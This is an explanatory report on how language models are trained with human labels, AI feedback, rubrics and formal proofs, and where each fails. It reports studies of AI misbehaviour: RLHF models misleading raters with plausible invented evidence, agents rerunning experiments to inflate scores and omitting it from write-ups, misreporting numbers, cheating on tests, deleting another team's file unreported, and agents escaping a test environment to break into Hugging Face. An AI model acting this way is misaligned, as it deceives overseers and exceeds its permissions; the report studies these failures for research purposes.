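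Expert raters make fewer mistakes about the subject, and their labels can be more useful than a larger number of ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues' specialist dataset has about 40,000 comparisons, while Meta used 1.4 million for Llama 2. Reward models trained on the specialist dataset scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, about 10 points above the best earlier result. The labels may not account for the whole gain, because the earlier reward models differed in other ways too. Expertise also helps little when preferences are almost evenly split. Patwardhan and colleagues report that each comparison takes an hour, so detecting a 52–48 preference would take one expert well over two years of full-time work.

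Some developers may be buying the wrong mix of data. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) varied the proportions of demonstrations and preference labels in more than 1,000 training runs on models with under 10 billion parameters. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with 25% demonstrations worked about as well as 20,000 with 75% demonstrations. With fewer than 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. A better mix gets more from the same budget, but it doesn't make raters agree or make similar answers easier to tell apart.

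Fresh labels on the current model's answers are the most direct remedy for over-optimisation, because they teach the reward model about the kind of answers the model now writes. Suppose a developer divides the training into k rounds and trains a new reward model for each. By the formula in Gao and colleagues, covering the same total distance d then adds

b·d·log k

to the final quality. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so going from 8 rounds to 16 helps only as much as going from 1 to 2.

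If a developer instead ran every round to its own peak, the formula would give ten times the improvement for ten rounds. That overstates the gain, because it assumes that a and b stay the same in every round. Meta's data suggests that they change, since raters expressed weaker preferences in the later weekly batches. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining reward models on updated human feedback slows over-optimisation but brings smaller gains each time.

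None of this helps much when people want different things. One response is to model the raters separately. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates each rater's reliability from their pattern of agreement with the others. It then gives a pair of responses less weight in training when reliable raters disagree about it, whereas an ordinary majority vote treats a 3–2 split like a 5–0 one. The weights range from 0.5 for an even split to nearly 1 for a unanimous vote, so contested pairs still have considerable influence. The method works best for correcting careless ratings. It assumes that each pair has one true preference, so it may treat a person with minority tastes as unreliable.

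Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models favour one answer about as strongly when raters are divided as when they agree. Their alternative predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number, and was considerably better at identifying which pairs of answers people would disagree about. A developer could use these predictions to have the model ask users what they want in such cases. Modelling the preferences of each rater or group separately would go further, but it leaves fewer labels for each, which makes slight preferences even harder to detect.

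## What happens when people cannot judge the work they are rating?

When raters can't spot an error, they may prefer the answer that contains it, and RLHF then trains the model to write more answers like that one. Collecting more labels averages out raters' careless mistakes, but not mistakes that most of them make.

### How a bug can win the vote

Suppose a model writes two programs that calculate holiday pay. Program A is correct but clumsy. Program B is tidy and clearly explained, but it underpays anyone who joined the company on 29 February. Suppose 70% of raters miss the bug, and 80% of them choose the tidier program. The other 30% of raters spot it and choose A. Program B then wins 56% of the comparisons (0.7 × 0.8).

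By the sigmoid formula, a reward model that fits these labels perfectly scores B, the flawed program, 0.24 higher than A. More labels only make this result more certain. A majority of three raters picks B 59% of the time, a majority of 101 does so 89% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 almost always does.

Reinforcement learning then turns this slight preference into a strong one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the standard result that, in an idealised form of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With β at 0.1, a reward difference of 0.24 multiplies the odds of B against A by about 11. A model that wrote B 20% of the time and A 80% of the time before training would write B 74% of the time afterwards.

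Slightly better raters would reverse the outcome. If 60% of them missed the bug instead of 70%, B would win 48% of the comparisons, and the same training would cut B's share from 20% to 10%. In this example, slightly improving the raters' skill helps a developer far more than adding any number of labels.

### An experiment with real raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens in practice, using 7-billion-parameter models and two tasks with known correct answers.

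In the reading task, the model was given a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers. It chose one and argued for it. Thirty-five freelancers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, the model wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge whether the program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Raters in both tasks earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether the output came from before or after RLHF.

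For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one reward model on people's judgments of similar arguments and another on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model on them, so they rewarded a program for passing the problem's two easiest tests, because the students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

RLHF made people approve the models' answers more often but barely changed how often the answers were right. The last column of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

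| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Raters who chose at random between the two reading answers would have been wrong 50% of the time, so an error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing.

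The models had become better at defending wrong answers. Before RLHF, a model's argument might switch sides partway through or rely on invented, irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was plausible, with statistics and apparent quotations. Its wrong programs had more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, so the students found them harder to read and depended more on their own tests, which the programs often passed in full. In one case, the RLHF model's program passed all of the student's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program was more readable and passed 58.3% of the full set, but it failed the student's first test.

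Wen and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the experiment, so a few easily misled people didn't cause the result. The students also spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the models gave more right answers and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

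The programming data also shows why agreement between raters is a poor guide to accuracy. The students' judgments correlated at 0.63 with each other, 0.59 with the result of the two easiest tests, and only 0.49 with the result of the full set of tests. The students agreed partly because they all relied on the same kind of easy test.

However, the size of these effects probably depends on the set-up. Reading a 5,000-token passage in three minutes requires a speed of more than 1,200 words a minute, about five times the usual rate, so the raters had to rely heavily on the model's argument. People with an hour would surely have done better. But the first reward model for the reading task was trained on judgments from people without a time limit, and using it still produced misleading arguments. The programming result is weaker evidence about commercial RLHF, because Wen and colleagues deliberately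 rewarded programs for passing easy tests. They also didn't compare raters of different abilities.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern on different tasks. After RLHF, more than 80% of the model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, up 48% from the baseline. On marketplace questions, the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, weasel words and true but misleading statements. These increases were smaller on political questions, between about 4% and 10%.

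### Models that agree with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user when it should correct them. Raters may reward it because they share the user's mistake, or because they prefer the agreeable answer even when they are able to check it. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites an analysis of Anthropic's preference data in which people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs.

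In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after the model became so flattering that it was unreliable. Shapira and colleagues cite the company's explanation that it had given too much weight to short-term preference signals in post-training. People can enjoy an answer when they read it but later regret relying on it, and a rating collected immediately cannot reflect that regret.

In 2026, Shapira and colleagues measured how often public reward models favour agreement. They added a mistaken belief to factual questions, for example by having the user tentatively suggest a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the endorsing answers scored higher on average.

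They then used best-of-n sampling to choose a model's answers. Choosing from more answers made the model more sycophantic on questions where the reward model favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the rest. Their mathematical analysis assumes an unlimited supply of labels, so the bias it describes doesn't come from having too few labels.

The strength of training can matter as much as the labels. Suppose a model can give one correction or any of ten agreeable answers. Raters prefer each of nine agreeable answers to the correction 60% of the time, but they prefer the correction to the tenth, which is absurdly flattering, 99% of the time. On average, the agreeable answers score slightly lower than the correction, so light training makes the model agree a little less. Heavy training makes it agree more, because it learns to avoid the tenth answer and settles on the other nine. A developer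 that tested only lightly trained versions would wrongly conclude that its labels were safe.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the model endorses a false belief. This requires a way to detect when the user is wrong and when the model is agreeing, and a model in training might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The researchers also suggest, but have not tested, having different people write a prompt and judge the answers, since one person's misconceptions would affect both.

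Agents may have more opportunities to be sycophantic because they work through many steps and often receive corrections along the way. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that many safety methods assume human input improves a model's behaviour. If each round of input also pressures the model to agree, closer supervision by a mistaken person could make the work worse.

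### What it would cost to grade long tasks properly

Raters in the original RLHF experiments could read an answer in a minute or two, but models now attempt much longer work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at the evaluation organisation METR conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities models need for AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR measures the length of a task by how long people take to do it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the task length that leading models could manage doubled every four months in METR's original results. METR has since added tasks that take people far longer. When no program can check such work, an expert has to grade it.

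The measured task lengths are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that METR's estimate of how fast task length is growing holds up well, but that an error as large as the difference between individual testers would change the lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A task length measured as 10 hours could then be from about 4 to 23 hours.

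Suppose a task takes a skilled person 27 hours, and an expert has to grade every attempt at it. The cost of grading a batch of rollouts is

cost = number of rollouts × hours to do the task × checking time as a fraction of doing time × hourly pay

The table assumes that experts earn $100 an hour and that batches are as large as NVIDIA's for Nemotron 3 Ultra (8,192 rollouts).

| Checking time as a share of doing time | Hours per rollout | Hours for one task (16 rollouts) | Hours for one batch | Cost of one batch |
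|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7 | 43 | 22,000 | $2.2 million |
| 25% | 6.8 | 108 | 55,000 | $5.5 million |
| 100% | 27 | 432 | 221,000 | $22 million |

Even if checking a piece of work takes only a tenth as long as doing it, checking one batch would take eleven people a year, and training uses many batches. A developer could have experts label a sample and train a reward model on it, but the sample would be expensive too. Detecting a 60–40 preference takes about 200 comparisons, each between two pieces of work that took 27 hours each. At the same checking speed, those comparisons would take 1,080 hours and cost $108,000.

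Researchers who have tried to grade long work carefully have graded very little of it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model usage for each. The researchers who wrote those papers graded the results, because they had spent months on the same questions. They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Each review took days of an expert's time, which is why Kirgis and colleagues covered only two papers. Epoch AI has tested models on its own employees' tasks, such as graphic design and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, say that holding models to the standard they expect of colleagues takes more work than running most ordinary benchmarks.

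A grader can't save much time by reading only the model's own summary, because it may leave out how the model got its results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new post-training method, giving each model 3,000 GPU-hours. Sol achieved 15% of the improvement of a recent method designed by people, and Fable 5 achieved none. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and used the best results, even though their transcripts show they recognised that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up didn't mention its own reruns.

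Reporting only the best of several runs can make a useless method look good. If scores vary between identical runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. To discover this, a grader has to go through the logs and count the runs. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would need to check all of the models' research carefully, which cancels out much of the benefit of having models do it.

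Logs are slow to read as well. HackBench, a test from Meta, contains 169 logs of research agents, all of which include cheating. Researchers inserted the cheating into 128 of them, and it occurred naturally in the other 41. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) reports that the typical log is over a million characters long. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 11 hours to read a million characters. The agents ran an average of 264 commands per log, and typically only one was a cheat. Models read faster, but the best one scored only 64.88 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of cheats it found with the share of its accusations that were correct.

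Experts can also be fooled when they skim. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the researcher peralice (2026) describes looking over runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating and at first taking them for false alarms because the model's explanations were convincing. A closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. The post describes its findings as very tentative, but in this case a hurried human review would have made the labels less accurate.

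People at AI companies may be getting less practice at this kind of checking. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code any more. They found that reviewers in leading open-source AI projects wrote fewer comments per line as the amount of code grew. They also cite randomised experiments in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library became worse at reading and debugging code. They propose that independent auditors ask developers to explain their work without AI assistance, and stop a project if nobody on the team can.

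### Is checking easier than doing?

Supervisors don't need to be as capable as the model if they can recognise good work that they couldn't have produced. For some tasks, they clearly can. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can check the answer by multiplying 83 by 97. Filled-in sudoku grids and mathematical proofs written for a computer to check are also easier to verify than to produce.

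Code is easy to check only when it has good tests. Wen and colleagues trained models on the same programming problems with different sets of tests. Training on a full set, about 34 per problem, made the model better at programming, while training on the two easiest tests mostly made it better at fooling the students who judged its code. The full set made checking easy because someone had already done the hard work of writing thorough tests.

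Even when checking is much quicker than doing, it may not be accurate enough to train on. Suppose a model solves a task with probability p, and a checker approves every correct attempt and a fraction m of the wrong ones. The share of approved attempts that are correct is

p / (p + (1 − p)m)

If the checker approves 5% of wrong attempts and the model succeeds half the time, 95% of the approved attempts are correct. If the model succeeds only 2% of the time, the figure drops to 29%, so most of the attempts that training reinforces are wrong. If the checker approved 48% of wrong attempts, as the programming students did, the figure at that success rate would be 4%. Checkers therefore need to be more accurate on harder tasks, which are usually also harder to check.

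Even experts are unreliable judges of good research. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which the AI conference NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process. But experts can recognise bad research fairly reliably. The reviewers of the agents' two papers were confident in rejecting them. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff also thought that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful. So developers can use human judgment to train a model to stop doing poor research, but it is much less reliable for distinguishing decent research from excellent research.

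AI reviewers also rejected the agents' drafts and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But they mixed serious objections with trivial ones, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good paper, because the reviewers saw only bad ones.

Long reports are also hard to check, partly because they contain so many claims. A reader might verify one claim in five minutes, but checking all 200 claims in a report would take almost 17 hours. If only one claim is false, a random check of 20 would have a 10% chance of catching it. A reader who verified all 200 could still miss something the report left out, such as Sol's repeated training runs.

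Security is even harder to judge, because a reviewer has to rule out every possible attack when just one is enough to compromise the program. If a program fails on one input in a million, a thousand random tests have only a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, but an attacker who knows about the flaw can trigger it every time. Tests that are good enough to show that a program usually works may therefore provide little evidence about whether it is safe.

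A developer can save expert time if it knows which answers are most likely to be wrong. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had models audit patient records and tested rules for deciding which cases to pass to a clinician. Two models had almost the same accuracy (72.8% and 72.5%), but to reach 76% reliability, clinicians had to review 39.2% of the first model's cases and only 29.6% of the second's.

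## How far can AI feedback and automatic checks replace human labels?

Automatic checks can replace human labels completely when a developer can define success exactly, as in formal mathematics. AI feedback works for a much wider range of tasks and costs far less than human labelling, but a model that grades answers makes mistakes, and reinforcement learning can teach the model being trained to exploit them. With either method, people still have to decide what to reward.

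### Principles in place of labels

The best-known early experiment with AI feedback is Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which trained an assistant to be harmless without any human labels of harmful answers. The researchers wrote a "constitution" of about ten principles in plain English and had a model apply them.

In "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", researchers started with a model trained only to be helpful, so it would assist with almost anything. In one example, they asked it how to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and it recommended an app. When they asked it to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, it replied that hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. They then asked it to rewrite the answer, and the new version advised against hacking. They repeated the critique and revision several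 times for each prompt, using a randomly chosen principle each time, and fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the revised answers.

The second stage was ordinary RLHF, except that a model labelled the answers for harmlessness. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and the labelling model chose the one that better followed one of the principles. Bai and colleagues mixed these labels with human labels for helpfulness, trained a reward model on both, and used it for reinforcement learning. People still supplied the principles, the helpfulness labels and many of the harmful prompts.

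Crowdworkers judged the finished assistant less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human labels. But the comparison probably overstates the benefit of AI feedback. The crowdworkers who produced the older labels had rewarded evasive answers, such as declining to discuss a controversial question, while those who compared the finished models were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. Part of the improvement may therefore come from rewarding less evasive answers, which human labellers with better instructions might also have done. AI feedback has a clearer advantage in speed, because a developer can change which answers are rewarded by rewriting a principle and generating new labels, instead of collecting tens of thousands more from people.

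### Rubrics, and how models game them

A short list of principles can't tell a grader which facts belong in the answer to a particular medical question. For that, developers use a separate rubric for each prompt. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this formula to turn a grader's yes-or-no decisions into a reward:

reward = (weight of desirable criteria met + weight of undesirable criteria avoided) / total weight

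Suppose someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen with lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug. The rubric gives 5 points for warning about kidney damage, 3 for advising the person to ask a pharmacist and 2 for suggesting paracetamol instead. It also has an undesirable criterion, recommending more than the maximum dose, and an answer earns 5 points for avoiding it. An answer that includes the warning, suggests paracetamol and doesn't recommend an overdose scores (5 + 2 + 5) / 15, or 0.8. An empty answer scores 5 / 15, or 0.33, because it doesn't recommend an overdose.

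Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI used rubrics to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini, a fairly weak model, as the grader, and others used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, a panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met. The third column of the table shows the share of these criteria that all three models rejected. For the last column, judges rated the answers from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric.

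| Grader and subject | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits that the panel rejected | Change in overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% | −2.26 |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% | −1.65 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend | −0.95 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend | −0.31 |

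Even if a grader is right most of the time, most of the new credits it gives during training can still be false. Suppose a model's answers fail 100 criteria, and training teaches it to meet 10 of them. If the grader also wrongly marks 9 of the other 90 as met, almost half of the new credits are false.

The false credits fell into three groups of similar size. The grader accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, inferred something the answer never stated, or accepted something merely related to what the criterion required. The weak grader gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but they were split among the three groups in nearly the same proportions.

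Even a perfect grader wouldn't solve the problem, because a model can also exploit gaps in the rubric. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the medical answers of the model trained with the stronger grader on 85.8% of prompts. The same three models, judging without the rubric, preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. This is probably because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including certain content, and only 8.6% for being correct or avoiding faults. Rubric writers can easily list the facts an answer should contain, but they would struggle to list every false or irrelevant thing it might add.

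Models did all the judging in this comparison, so it doesn't prove that people would have preferred the original answers. An automated system also wrote the rubrics, but rubrics written by experts may have the same imbalance. In HealthBench, a medical test for which physicians wrote the rubrics, 76.1% of the weight rewards answers for what they include.

Mahmoud and colleagues found an inexpensive way to estimate when scores from a panel of stronger models peak. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns what the rubric rewards. In every run, it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak. The weak grader's own scores could not be used this way, because they kept rising until about the end of training. A developer could use this measure to decide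 when to stop training, without paying for the panel.

### What tests and proofs certify

A unit test shows only that a program gave the expected result on the inputs someone chose. A formal proof offers a much stronger guarantee. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, against the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Lean is a language for writing such proofs.

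Formal proof is an excellent training signal because a sound proof checker never approves an invalid proof. A checker that sometimes approves wrong answers does the most harm on hard tasks, where correct attempts are rare. A sound proof checker's approvals are reliable even if the model succeeds only once in a million attempts. Google DeepMind trained its AlphaProof system on feedback from the Lean proof checker in 2024.

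In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. A person who spent ten seconds on each line would need more than 23 years of full-time work to read it, but volunteers verified it in about a day.

According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved matched Mathlib's statement. Several checkers, some written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. One of them took less than 28 minutes (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

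A proof checker saves people from reading the proof, but someone still has to read the statement, because the checker confirms that the proof establishes the statement and doesn't check whether the statement is the one people meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right: for all natural numbers a, b and c, and any n of 3 or more, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, so this is false when a, b and c are all zero. That mistake would come to light because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem easier is more dangerous in training, because a model could earn the reward by proving something trivial.

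Mismatches between papers and their Lean code are fairly common. OpenAI published Lean code with 290 of its theorems in October 2026, and the Xena blogger estimates that for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. Checking a statement can also be hard. A formal version of the classification of finite simple groups, a landmark theorem in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blogger hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully.

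Proof checkers can have bugs too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in the bugs people found in Lean's checkers in 2026, as AI models became very good at finding them. Breitner had never seen a model try to exploit one unless somebody asked it to. But a developer that trains models on proofs has more reason to worry, since a model that stumbled on such a bug could use it to pass every task. Breitner responded by writing a checker with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem, and volunteers used it to check the Riemann proof.

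Formal proof is useful only when somebody can state the goal in a formal language. This is possible for mathematics and some software, but not for a goal such as making a letter to a grieving customer kind enough.

### What the same money buys

When no program can check the work, a developer has to use human labels, AI feedback, or a mix of both. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) measured which of the two brings more improvement for the same money.

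Banerjee and colleagues post-trained three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5) on two tasks, giving helpful answers in conversation and summarising Reddit posts. Each training example was a pair of answers with a preference label. The human data came from existing datasets. The researchers estimated its cost at $1.30 per pair, based on crowdworker costs for a 2022 dataset.

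For the synthetic data, an 8-billion-parameter model invented the conversations and posts and wrote both answers in each pair. A 32-billion-parameter model then compared each pair 32 times, and the majority verdict became the label. This cost about 1 cent per pair for conversations and 2 cents for summaries. Nearly all of the money went to judging. For the conversations, generating the text cost $16 and judging it cost $1,053.

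Banerjee and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers and then trained it on the preference labels with DPO. Another AI judge, gpt-oss-20b, compared the trained model's answers with reference answers on 2,048 prompts. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge preferred the trained model's answer. The table shows how many summary pairs each budget buys and Qwen's win rate after training on the human-labeled pairs.

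| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic pairs | Qwen's win rate with human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | 0 | 41% |
| $100 | 76 | 5,200 | 33% |
| $300 | 230 | 15,500 | 20% |
| $1,000 | 769 | 51,500 | 28% |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | Not tested | 52% |

At every budget from $100 to $1,000, synthetic data did at least as well as human data on both tasks. Most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars, after which win rates levelled off or fell. Olmo's win rate for helpfulness dropped from 87.6% to 79.4% when the budget reached $1,000.

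Human data helped little at these budgets, because they bought at most a few hundred examples. But it kept improving the models as the budget grew, and at $13,000 it beat the best synthetic result on helpfulness for Llama and Qwen, though not for Olmo. On summaries, it never matched the best synthetic result. Llama won 59% of comparisons with $13,000 of human data and 72% with its best synthetic budget. Banerjee and colleagues also tried spending 1–5% of the $13,000 on synthetic data and the rest on human data. On average, these mixtures nearly always did worse than the better source alone.

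A developer with a few hundred dollars should clearly start with synthetic data. It's less clear that the AI labels were better than the human ones, because the prompts and answers in the datasets also differed. The choice of human dataset also mattered a great deal. Training on one dataset, in which people's preferences were inferred from Reddit comment scores, made every model worse.

The AI judge that scored the results may also have favoured models trained on another AI judge's preferences. To check the judge, two of the researchers labelled 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, the judge agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time, and they agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summaries, where synthetic data had a larger advantage, the two researchers agreed only 60% of the time, barely more than chance, so their labels don't provide a firm standard for checking the judge.

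Where synthetic data stops helping probably also depends on the set-up. A single small model wrote all of it, and data from a stronger model might improve results further. The cost gap between human and synthetic data could also be wider. At Lambert's $5 to $20 per label, the 10,000 human pairs would cost $50,000 to $200,000 instead of $13,000.

### Labels from the model's own consistency

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) goes further and removes the outside judge. Its method searches for the set of labels that is most coherent according to a pre-trained model. For a collection of solutions to mathematics problems, for example, it looks for true-or-false labels that let the model predict each label from all the others. It also penalises contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same problem as correct. The model then trains on these labels.

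In tests of mathematical correctness, truthfulness and helpfulness, this method matched training on correct labels and beat training on crowdworkers' labels. But it can only bring out ideas that already stand out to the model. It did no better than guessing on an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun. Checking for coherence also can't expose mistakes that the model makes consistently.

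### When judges share a blind spot

AI judges can also be consistent without being right. In the fixed-budget study, the judge voted 32 times on each pair of conversations, and an average of 91.9% of its votes matched the majority. This figure measures how repeatable the judge's labels are, not whether they are correct.

Adding different judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three judges are each wrong about 10% of answers. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong about the same answer 0.1% of the time. If half of each judge's errors come from a shared blind spot, all three are wrong at least 5% of the time, or at least 50 times as often. Reinforcement learning then amplifies these shared errors, just as it amplifies the errors of human raters.

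The two graders in the rubric experiment failed in the same ways, but OpenAI made both, so this is weak evidence about graders from different companies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which proposes a remedy for rubric gaming, scores each answer with both the training judge and a stronger model from a different family. The difference between the two scores indicates how much the training judge overrates the model being trained. The paper treats the stronger judge's score as the best available estimate of quality, which may still be wrong.

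Some judges also favour longer answers, or favour an answer because of its position in the pair. Developers can reduce position bias by shuffling the order of the answers, as Banerjee and colleagues did. A judge's preference for its own writing is harder to remove. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in 2024 that models favoured their own summaries over those of other models and people, and that fine-tuning a model to recognise its own writing strengthened the preference. A model trained on such a judge's labels may pick up the judge's style whether or not users like it.

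### How often models cheat

Automatic checks are not biased by taste, but models can pass them without doing the work. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often this happens by giving the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports the results for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

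| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. A check that measured only free space would have passed this run.

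These averages can hide where a model cheats. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, about the same as Claude Fable 5.2. A developer whose tasks resemble that scenario would see cheating far more than 4% of the time.

Cheating is common in security tests, where models have to break into simulated systems. Britain's AI Security Institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and all five cheated, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found much higher rates. On average, its 22 models passed 41.5% of tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. The cheating included searching the internet for published solutions. If a developer had rewarded every pass, more than a third of the attempts it reinforced would have been cheats. Rates for ordinary work could be lower, because models that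 are looking for weaknesses in a target may be more likely to find them in the test as well.

Telling models not to cheat helps only partly. In the same study, the strictest instructions reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but made four models cheat more. Asking models about their cheating afterwards is also unreliable. UK AISI found that models didn't consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.

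Rejecting a cheat may not stop it from spreading if other agents have already seen it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see one another's work. After an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of the agents went on to cheat, compared with 94% after a teammate's cheat had succeeded. These agents learned from what they read, without further training, but developers that train agents in teams could face the same problem.

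Researchers can measure cheating more reliably by planting opportunities for it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds loopholes into programming tasks so that a program can detect when a model uses one. This removes the need for a human or AI judge, but it catches only cheating that uses the planted loopholes.

Cheating can cause harm beyond wasted training. InternetUA cites an August 2026 Anthropic study, which found that models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways. InternetUA also describes a July incident in which OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a security test.

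### The work that people still do

People still choose the principles, since no automatic check can settle what a model should refuse. Bai and colleagues picked theirs in a fairly ad hoc way and thought a wider group should revise them. People also decide which tasks are worth training on and make sure a test or formal statement captures what they wanted.

Rubrics need human attention throughout training, even if a model writes the first draft. Someone has to read high-scoring answers, notice when they become bloated or inaccurate, and add penalties for those faults.

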